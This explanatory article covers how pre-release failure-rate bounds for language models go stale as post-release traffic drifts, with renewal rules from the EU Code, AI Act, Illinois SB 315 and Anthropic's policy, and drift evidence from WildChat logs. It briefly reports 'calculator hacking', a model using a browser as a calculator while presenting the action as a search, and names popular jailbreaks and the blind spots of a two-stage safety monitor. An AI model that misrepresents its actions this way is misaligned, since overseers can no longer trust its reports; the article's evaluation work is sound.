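# How language model traffic changes after release, and how long a pre-release failure-rate bound stays valid

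## What a pre-release failure-rate bound says

A failure-rate bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence, on the share of interactions in which a language model fails. A developer can compute one before release by running the model on a sample of prompts and counting the failures. Developers define failure according to the harm they are worried about. One test may count replies that contain instructions for making chlorine gas, and another may count sessions in which a coding agent (a model that takes many steps on a programming task and calls software tools) deletes an important database.

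The developer computes the bound from a test sample but wants to apply it to traffic, meaning the prompts, conversations and agent sessions the model receives after release. This traffic can change even if the model stays the same.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, credits the arithmetic behind the bound to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Software engineers have their own version. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) focuses on the probability that a system fails on a randomly occurring demand, given an "operational profile" that describes which demands occur and how often.

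### From 3,000 clean tests to 0.1%

Suppose that a developer runs 3,000 independent test prompts and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, one prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 0.01%, a clean run of 3,000 would happen about 74% of the time, so a clean run is hardly evidence against that rate. With a true rate of 0.2% it would happen about once in 400 attempts. The 95% upper bound is the rate in between at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

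(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 the result is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for n = 3,000 it gives 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. They worried that colleagues were reporting zero complications and concluding that an operation was safe. They took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, and calculated how high the risk could still be. Depending on the size of the series, the answer ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

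The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, a run of 3,000 trials would have no failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model fails less often than 0.1%. To calculate that probability, the developer also needs a prior belief about the rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses the most pessimistic prior that fits what the assessor already knows.

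Statistical software may report a larger bound for the same data. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but with zero failures the lower limit is 0%, and the true rate can't be below that. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the upper limit is then a 97.5% bound, which is about 0.12% for 3,000 tests with no failures. Failures in the sample also raise the bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the general formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If one of the 3,000 prompts fails, that formula gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 0.16%.

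The formula depends on several conditions even if traffic never changes. The tests must be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 templates with ten paraphrases each, and the ten always pass or fail together, the developer has only as much evidence as 300 tests would give, and the bound is 1%. Whoever labels the replies must also recognise failures. If they miss half of them, a 0.1% bound becomes 0.2%. The developer must also fix the number of tests beforehand, because checking the bound after every batch and stopping once it looks low enough raises the risk of error above the stated 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, but for a related quantity, the probability that the next interaction shows a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

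A smaller bound requires proportionally more tests: 30,000 prompts without a failure for 0.01%, and 300,000 for 0.001%. Even a 0.1% bound is a modest assurance at the scale of a commercial service, because it limits how often failures occur without ruling them out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will produce about 1,000 failures in a million interactions, and has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000.

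### The same-distribution assumption

The p in the formula is the failure rate on prompts from whatever source supplied the test sample. The developer can apply the bound to public use only by assuming that future interactions come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues assume a "fixed target deployment distribution" from which every test input comes. Jones and colleagues write the assumption as D_eval = D_deploy, where the two terms are the distributions of queries at evaluation and at deployment. They add in a footnote that a beta test with real users brings the two distributions closer but does not handle shifts over time.

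The assumption doesn't limit how difficult or hostile the prompts can be. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certificates for models that grade other models. These certificates cover jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and multi-turn conversations, provided that they occur in the certified distribution as they do in later use. They do not cover "a change to the distribution itself."

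When traffic drifts, the original test still supports the claim that the model fails on at most 0.1% of prompts like the test prompts, at 95% confidence, but it no longer supports claims about current traffic, such as "the model fails in at most 0.1% of conversations". Such a claim may still be true, since drift can lower a failure rate as well as raise it. Once the mismatch between the test prompts and current traffic exceeds a tolerance that the developer chose in advance, the bound is stale, and the developer needs to renew it by running new tests or reweighting the old ones to match current traffic.

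In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier model's traffic, had a candidate model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. This is about as close to real use as a pre-release test can get, but they still ask readers to treat the rates as conditional on the traffic they sampled, because "usage distributions are not fixed".

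### Four ways in which traffic can change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) calls the general phenomenon "natural prompt distribution shift" and observes that the way people use language models changes over time, across places and between groups of users. The paper measures the shift from the prompts developers used to fine-tune the model. For a failure-rate bound, the shift should be measured from the test sample, and traffic can move away from that sample in four ways.

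The task mix, which is the share of traffic in each category of use, such as coding or health questions, can change. The overall failure rate is an average of the category failure rates, weighted by those shares, so it changes when the shares change, even if the model performs as well as before in every category. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. The model would get about 16% of questions wrong with an 80:20 mix of the two sets, and about 38% with a 20:80 mix. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the evaluation, because nobody had measured how often real users bring each kind of task.

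The user population can change while each category's share of traffic stays the same. Health questions may remain at a tenth of traffic while the people asking them shift from nurses to worried parents, or from English speakers to speakers of a language in which the developer did little testing. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a usage profile would have to cover language, expertise and the user's history, among other circumstances, but deployment records often contain little data on the smaller groups.

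Interactions can grow longer after release. A sample of single prompts doesn't include the later messages of a long conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

Finally, the content of prompts can change within a category. When a new medicine comes on the market or a new jailbreak circulates, users ask for things that no test prompt covered, though a classifier would still label their prompts "health" or "chemistry". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons as reasons past conversations may not match later ones. Any of these can also alter the task mix.

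These changes often happen together, since new users bring new tasks, but they need different remedies. A developer who kept the test results by category can correct for a new task mix by reweighting them, without running new tests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this kind of calculation for multi-agent systems. It divides demands into groups of similar difficulty, estimates the failure probability in each, and combines the estimates using usage shares taken from a log. The uncertainty range for the shares narrows as the log grows. Prompts of a kind that the sample never contained need new tests, because there are no old results to reweight.

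A model update differs from all four because it changes how the system responds to a given prompt, whereas traffic drift changes which prompts arrive. OpenAI's researchers write on the company's alignment blog that a model's behaviour "is always conditional on the context that elicits it". An observed failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompts it receives, and separating their effects takes an experiment that holds one fixed.

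Williams and colleagues ran such an experiment with GPT-5.4. They had it answer conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and then from its own, using the same test software both times so that any difference in misbehaviour came from the conversations. If that difference had been the only source of error, the largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest error in the actual forecast was far bigger. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, and found 35.2 after release. They attribute most of that gap to differences between the test environment and the live product, which can make a bound wrong on launch day, before traffic has drifted.

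Changes in traffic are harder to separate from changes to the model in live data. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical misbehaviour category, rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, during the same periods, so this variation is not strong evidence of traffic drift. For a failure-rate bound, a new system prompt counts as a model update, even when the model keeps its name.

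### Per message, per conversation, per user, per day

The choice of denominator can change a failure rate several times over. Williams and colleagues count misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, while *More Agents, More Reliable?* counts failures per demand, meaning one complete input to the whole workflow, however many steps the agents take. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user percentages are higher because a user counts if even one of their messages that week qualifies. These figures measure signs in what users write, not model failures, but the denominator affects failure rates in the same way.

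The failure rate can also rise when measured in one unit while falling in another. The figures below are invented and assume that no user encounters more than one failure a day.

| | Launch day | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Conversations per user | 2 | 1 |
| Replies per conversation | 4 | 10 |
| Failures per reply | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Failures per conversation | 0.08% | 0.10% |
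| Failures per user | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Failures per day | 800 | 2,000 |

The failure rate per reply has halved, and the rate per user has fallen by more than a third. But a conversation is now more likely to contain a failure, and the service produces two and a half times as many failures a day. If a developer had advertised a failure rate of "under 0.1%" without giving a unit, the claim would have been true per reply throughout, but false per user from the first day.

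A failure-rate bound applies only to the unit that was tested. If the 3,000 prompts were all opening messages, the 0.1% bound applies to first replies. If later replies are as safe on average as first replies, adding the ten risks shows that the chance of a failure in a ten-reply conversation is at most 1%, but the sample did not test that assumption.

Once the developer has defined the unit and the kind of failure, it can report the 0.1% bound in the release documents, but it is still unclear how long after launch the bound stays valid.

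## Four views on when to renew the bound

There are four main views on when to renew a bound. On the per-model view, the developer renews it only when the model changes. On the calendar view, the developer renews it at fixed intervals. On the trigger view, the developer renews it after a specified event, such as a feature launch or a measured shift in the task mix. On the monitoring view, the developer stops relying on the old test and estimates the failure rate continuously from live traffic.

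Most written rules combine these views. The rules discussed below schedule risk assessments, reports and audits, largely for catastrophic harms, and a failure-rate bound would be one piece of evidence among several. They are still the best guide to what regulators and developers accept as a reason to reassess a model.

### Renewing only when the model changes

The case for the per-model view rests on worst-case testing. A bound from typical prompts depends on the mix of uses, but a developer can avoid this by testing each kind of use separately. If it divides possible use into ten categories, runs 3,000 independent prompts in each and finds no failures, every category has a 95% bound of 0.1%. A weighted average of the ten rates can't exceed the largest of them, so 0.1% is also a bound on the overall rate for any task mix. Health questions could grow from 2% of traffic to 60% and the bound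 would still hold.

The developer doesn't have to loosen the bound because it ran ten tests at once. The claim is wrong only if the model fails on more than 0.1% of prompts in the worst category, and in that case the chance of seeing no failures in that category's 3,000 test prompts was at most 5%.

This protection requires ten times as many tests, and the bound is often much looser. For the two reading-comprehension sets on which GPT-4o's scores differed widely, a bound that holds for every mix can't be lower than 44.8%, the error rate on the harder set. The method also covers only the categories somebody thought to test, and assumes the prompts inside each category stay much the same.

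Capability tests take the worst-case idea further. They check whether a model can do something dangerous at all, regardless of how many users would ask for it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out several thresholds of this kind. A model crosses one of them if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A million extra coding questions don't affect whether the model has that ability. On this view, last year's test result still holds if the model hasn't changed.

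The same policy contains two reasons for doubt. Anthropic labels its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry concerns misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The company expects this entry to apply first to systems widely used inside AI companies and perhaps later to systems in government. A model could cross that threshold with no change to its weights if people came to rely on it more and gave it more access.

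The other reason is that attackers learn. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on weapons misuse but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". A safeguard test that included every jailbreak known in January is no longer a worst-case test if somebody publishes a more effective jailbreak in June. The per-model view is therefore better supported for what a model can do than for how well its safeguards hold.

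The closest legal equivalents to this view are duties that apply when a developer releases a model. Illinois has a new statute, SB 315, for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar rule. Developers that sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and a new one before they release any deliberate change that undermines their safety case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a process for "major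 deployment decisions".

How often the per-model view requires renewal depends on what counts as a change to the model. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and more inference compute (the computation a model spends on each answer), both of which a developer can change without retraining. If the per-model view includes such changes, it requires more frequent renewal than its name suggests. A company that replaces its models every few months would renew often either way. The view is weakest for a model that stays in service for years with the same weights and settings while its users change.

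### Renewing on fixed dates

Testing on fixed dates picks up even shifts that nobody noticed, whereas a developer that waits for an event must detect it and then admit that it matters. Outsiders can also check whether a report appeared on time much more easily than they can check a company's private judgement that a shift was too small to matter. Drug regulators also use fixed reporting dates.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers to the public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company says it will not publish a report with every new release. Just before a new report comes out, the information in the previous one may therefore be about seven months old.

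The European Commission's Code requires signatories to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. This report contains the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must also assess their overall safety framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if they have grounds to think it inadequate.

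A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have not changed since the last report. This exemption matters for traffic drift because it doesn't mention users. A model that launched as a coding assistant and now mostly answers health questions could qualify, although the change in use might call for an update under a separate clause. The developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

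The annual framework assessment covers traffic more fully. Signatories must consider how people use their models now and how they expect people to use them over the next 12 months. This amounts to a yearly forecast of use. Signatories review their procedures against that forecast but need not compute a failure rate.

Illinois's SB 315 also sets a yearly schedule. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large frontier developers must review their safety framework at least annually and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. From 2028 they must also pay for a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden, the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. A developer could pass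 with a failure-rate bound that no longer fits its traffic, as long as it had followed its own framework. Developers must also send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. California and New York also require annual updates to safety plans, according to the law firm Akerman, but have no comparable audit.

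Anthropic has already run into the main drawback of short intervals, which is rushed testing. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. The company then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It chose the new interval to suit the time that good testing takes, and its explanation did not mention how quickly risks or traffic change.

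Critics of fixed reporting also argue that it produces redundant documents when a model's risk hasn't changed, and takes safety engineers away from more useful work. When traffic changes suddenly, a fixed schedule can instead renew the bound too late. If the change is equally likely on any day of the cycle, a developer that renews every 12 months will go six months on average before testing the new traffic, and could go nearly a year.

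### Renewing after a named event

With triggers, a developer spends its testing budget when something has changed. If it plans to add web browsing in March, it can run new tests before the launch instead of waiting for a scheduled renewal in June. In a year without such an event, it spends nothing on renewal. This approach requires a list of events, a way to notice them and a rule for deciding which are big enough to require new tests.

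The main rules already contain such lists, usually next to fixed dates.

| Rule | Regular schedule | Events that call for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report every 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions; framework every 12 months | Material changes in capabilities, tools or use; serious incidents and near misses; evidence that earlier tests mislead |
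| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework review and audit every year | A new or substantially modified model |

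Of these events, only those in the Code include a change in how people use an unchanged model. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. One such ground is that the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially". Another is a development that undermines the "external validity" of earlier evaluations, meaning how far their results carry over to conditions outside the test. For a failure-rate bound, external validity includes the same-distribution assumption, so traffic drift would naturally count as such a development. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a material change in use.

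A signatory could set its own traffic trigger. The Model Report must describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, and must explain the assumptions behind that expectation. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, that is itself a ground for an update. A developer could list "health questions exceed 20% of conversations" as one of them. But the developer chooses which conditions to list, and it could instead list only changes to the model.

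The timing rules are stricter for changes that the developer makes deliberately. A developer that changes the model must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. If the model's use changes, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the change, so a shift that nobody measures never sets a deadline.

The Code also provides for lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, between full assessments. Signatories choose the "trigger points" for these evaluations and can define them by time, user access or inference compute, among other things. Opening a paid product to free users would fit under user access. A trigger point is a sensible time to use old test results, since the developer could quickly reweight them by category to judge whether a full renewal is worth the money.

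The Code applies to only a few companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations. The obligations also concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, so they usually wouldn't cover everyday failures such as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

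The AI Act has a separate trigger for high-risk systems, its category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. According to the Commission's *Recital 128*, a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system and undergo a new conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. The recital exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them.

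Intended purpose is narrower than actual use. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a company starts to advertise its general assistant as a tool for screening job applicants, the intended purpose changes even though the model doesn't. If users start screening applicants with it on their own and the documents stay the same, the intended purpose doesn't change on a literal reading. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, warns that applying a system to a new context may bring new duties and move it into a higher risk tier. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which may clarify the boundary.

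Anthropic's off-cycle updates depend on the model alone. The company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It would not analyse a change in what customers ask an existing model to do until the next Risk Report.

Slow drift is hard to catch with any list of events. Suppose that health questions make up 10% of traffic and their share grows by 5% a month. No single month's change looks like an event, yet after a year the share is about 18%. The developer can catch this drift by comparing current traffic with the test sample instead of with last month's traffic. A conflict of interest is harder to avoid, because under all of these rules the company that judges whether a change is material also pays for the new tests.

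### Measuring the failure rate in live traffic

Monitoring removes the need for the same-distribution assumption, because the test sample comes from the traffic itself. If a developer draws 3,000 random conversations from today's traffic and reviewers find no failures in them, it can state a 0.1% bound for today. It can draw another sample tomorrow without knowing which categories have grown or why.

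Live measurement also finds errors not caused by drift. For example, OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was inaccurate because the test environment differed from the live product. A developer that renewed its bound in the same test environment would probably have repeated the error, no matter how often it renewed.

Safety engineers have a more structured version of the idea, called a dynamic safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers traditionally complete it before the system enters service. In a dynamic safety case, they connect the argument to measurements from operation and revise it when the measurements contradict it. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024.

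Linking measurements to the safety argument is the difficult part. Denney and Pai (2024) address it in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, using the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. They use the risk model underlying the system's safety architecture to derive indicators that operators can measure, and revise the risk assessment based on the measurements. They also outline a formal notion of consistency between the indicators and the safety case, so that software can help keep the two consistent.

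Suppose a developer uses a dynamic safety case to claim that its language model fails in at most 0.1% of conversations. The claim depends on the test results and on an assumption that health questions make up no more than 15% of traffic. The developer measures that share every week. If this indicator reaches 18%, the assumption no longer holds, and the developer must run new tests, reweight the old results or withdraw the claim. The dynamic safety case thus combines monitoring with a trigger. The case is only as good as its list of assumptions, and an open-ended chatbot requires far more assumptions than an aircraft on a taxiway.

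Article 72 of the AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty to monitor. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and the article doesn't require a failure rate or specify a sample size. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for monitoring plans, which could add some of these details.

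Under the Code, signatories should also monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums for patterns of use. Most of these yield individual cases. A company that receives 40 reports of dangerous advice in a month knows the problem exists, but it can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many failures went unreported. Privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, also on the list, comes closer to what a bound requires, because the developer can draw a random sample from the logs.

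Developers monitor their models mainly to catch misuse. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers that guard against weapons-related requests, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), bug bounties and threat intelligence. Its October 2024 plans, in the Anthropic policy history, describe how a monitoring system can handle large volumes with little compute. A small model scans the content and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. This finds bad conversations efficiently but undercounts failures, because those the small model misses never reach the stronger one. To estimate a failure rate, the developer would also have to review a random sample of the conversations that the small model did not flag.

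Labelling takes the most work. Reviewers who can check 3,000 conversations a day need ten days to support a bound of 0.01%, and that bound applies to the average traffic over those ten days. Developers also can't check traffic they don't see, such as what people do with a model after downloading its published weights.

The more serious objection is ethical, because a monitoring system can count a failure only after a real user has received it. This may be acceptable for a counting error in a spreadsheet, but not for instructions that help somebody build a weapon.

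### What the choice depends on

An invented example helps show the disagreements. A model fails in 0.02% of coding conversations and 0.5% of health conversations. At launch, health makes up 10% of traffic and coding the rest, so the overall failure rate is 0.068%. The developer has stated a bound of 0.1%. The overall rate will exceed the bound when health passes about 17% of traffic.

The choice between these views depends partly on how far traffic moves. If the health share stays between 8% and 12% for as long as the model is in service, the 0.1% claim remains true, and the per-model view is right and requires the least work. If the share reaches 30%, the overall failure rate rises to 0.164%, and a developer that waits for the next model to renew the bound will be making a false claim in the meantime.

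It also matters whether traffic changes gradually or in jumps. If the health share grows by one percentage point a month, it passes 17% after about seven months. A developer that renews every six months will notice the rise before then, but one that renews every year will overstate the model's safety for about five months. But suppose the share jumps to 30% because the developer launches a feature for reading medical records the day after a scheduled renewal. Even with six-month renewals, the developer would overstate the model's safety for half a year. Requiring new tests before any feature launch would catch the jump in time but miss the gradual rise.

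A third disagreement is over whether such movement changes the failure rate at all. If the model failed in 0.068% of both kinds of conversation, the overall rate would stay the same even if all traffic became health conversations. Traffic might also move towards coding, which would make the old bound higher than necessary. Large changes in use are therefore weak evidence that a bound is out of date unless the developer knows how failure rates differ between categories. A worst-case bound would hold for any mix of categories, but it would be somewhere above 0.5%, a much less impressive figure to publish.

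Finally, the views differ on whether a developer can detect drift before it causes harm. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 random conversations a day. They would find about two failures a day before the jump to 30% and about five afterwards. Daily counts this small vary a lot by chance, so a statistical alarm might need several days to detect the increase. Meanwhile, users of a service with a million conversations a day would receive about 960 additional failures every day. The developer could detect the change much sooner from the task mix, because about 900 of the first day's 3,000 labeled conversations would concern health, instead of the expected 300.

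That early warning works only if the developer already has a health category and knows that the model fails more often in it. If the new failures come from a kind of request nobody has labelled, the developer can't detect the problem until the failures occur. Where even one failure would be a disaster, the developer has to rely on worst-case tests and safeguards in place before release.

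## How prompts changed in public conversation logs

Companies that run large chatbots publish few of their conversation logs. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Some researchers have therefore set up free chatbots and published what people typed. These logs are the best public evidence of how far traffic drifts, but only logs that record when each conversation took place can show it.

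### The logs and their users

The main dated log is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put two chatbots, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. Anyone could use them for free without an account, after agreeing on two successive screens that the researchers could publish the conversation. Each conversation has a timestamp, a country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which researchers use as a rough stand-in for a person.

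The researchers later released a larger version, WildChat-4.8M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) started from about 3.2 million of its conversations.

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers five months in 2023 and comes from a free website where people could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Each record contains an ID, the model's name, the text, the language and the output of an automatic content filter. The records have no timestamps, so researchers can't divide the public release into early and late conversations to look for drift within those five months.

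| | WildChat, first release | WildChat-4.8M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 9 March 2023 to 31 July 2025 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | About 3.2 million | 1 million |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | About 1.8 million | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI's GPT models | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in nearly half of conversations |
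| Timestamps | Yes | Yes | No |

Both websites attracted unusual users. Zhao and colleagues think most of their users had some connection with the IT community, and note that people shared the link on several Reddit forums. The lack of registration may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would otherwise avoid. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts first.

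The sites that produced LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat received different traffic, even though both were free and open in the same months of 2023. Coding and software were the most common topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 6.7% of opening prompts were about coding and 61.9% were writing tasks. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, shows a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests for image prompts in WildChat. A developer who tested a model on one site's prompts would have had little basis for applying the resulting failure-rate bound to the other site.

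### What a free website can't show about a commercial product

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with English-language conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, programming accounted for 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations. Creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Travel was more common on Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% on WildChat.

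Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the whole mix of tasks in WildChat and Copilot, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's least active users and 0.26 from its most active. WildChat therefore resembles the traffic of heavy users more than that of ordinary ones, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating it as typical.

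The trends can differ too. "Information gathering", meaning research that goes beyond looking up a fact, fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat conversations but rose from 12.7% to 19.2% on Copilot. The Copilot figures cover only April to September 2024, so the trends don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a Copilot developer who relied on WildChat could have prepared for a decline instead of a rise.

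The WildChat interface was a text box. Its logs can't show what happens to traffic when a company adds file uploads or a phone app, raises its prices, or sells the product to employers. People with confidential work or private medical questions may also have stayed away because they first had to agree to have their conversations published.

The researchers' own decisions also changed the traffic. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of its cost, but by January 2024 it was handling more conversations than the GPT-3.5 chatbot. A difference between summer and winter prompts in WildChat may therefore partly reflect which model was available, and a commercial product's traffic might not have changed in the same way.

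### Changes in what people asked for

Even with these limits, WildChat shows that the mix of tasks can change a great deal. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to sort conversations into nine purposes. They found that requests to write or edit text rose from 22.8% of conversations in March 2023 to 55.3% in August 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. If a developer had drawn a test sample in March 2023, writing and editing requests would have made up 2.4 times as large a share of traffic in August 2024 as of the sample, which is a growth factor of 2.4.

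A change this large could easily matter for a failure-rate bound. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model fails in 0.2% of text-generation conversations and 0.02% of all others. The change in WildChat's shares would then raise the overall failure rate from 0.06% to 0.12%, and a claim of "under 0.1%" would become false even though the model had not changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis in September 2024 because the traffic then changed abruptly. The number of conversations jumped on some days, and many of the new conversations seemed to come from programs that repeatedly sent the same instructions with different material. One program had the chatbot play a character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, which produced 200,698 conversations. Others screened job advertisements or reformatted recipe ingredients.

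Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the dataset. Removing the templated conversations had no significant effect on the trends before September 2024, so the growth in text generation doesn't seem to come from automated use.

A developer who wants to test on logged prompts also can't treat them all as independent tests, because some come from the same template. A random sample of 3,000 conversations from the enlarged release would include about 190 from the Blockman Go template alone. Zheng and colleagues found similar batches of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and suspect that people submitted them with scripts.

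The content of prompts also changes within a category, and jailbreaks are the clearest case. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. The most common, called "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 IP addresses, about one in a thousand of those in the dataset. An automatic filter flagged 62% of the replies to it as toxic, compared with 16% for the better-known "Do Anything Now". If users switch from one popular jailbreak to another, the failure rate can therefore change several-fold, even though a classifier would put both in the same category.

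WildChat also contains something close to a failure rate over time: the share of chatbot replies that were toxic. In April and May 2023, this share was higher than the share of user messages that were toxic. It fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. The explanation is plausible but rests largely on timing, and the GPT-4 chatbot going offline in July may also have affected the rate. If the explanation is right, the biggest change in this rate came from a new model, which a developer who takes the per-model view would have tested anyway.

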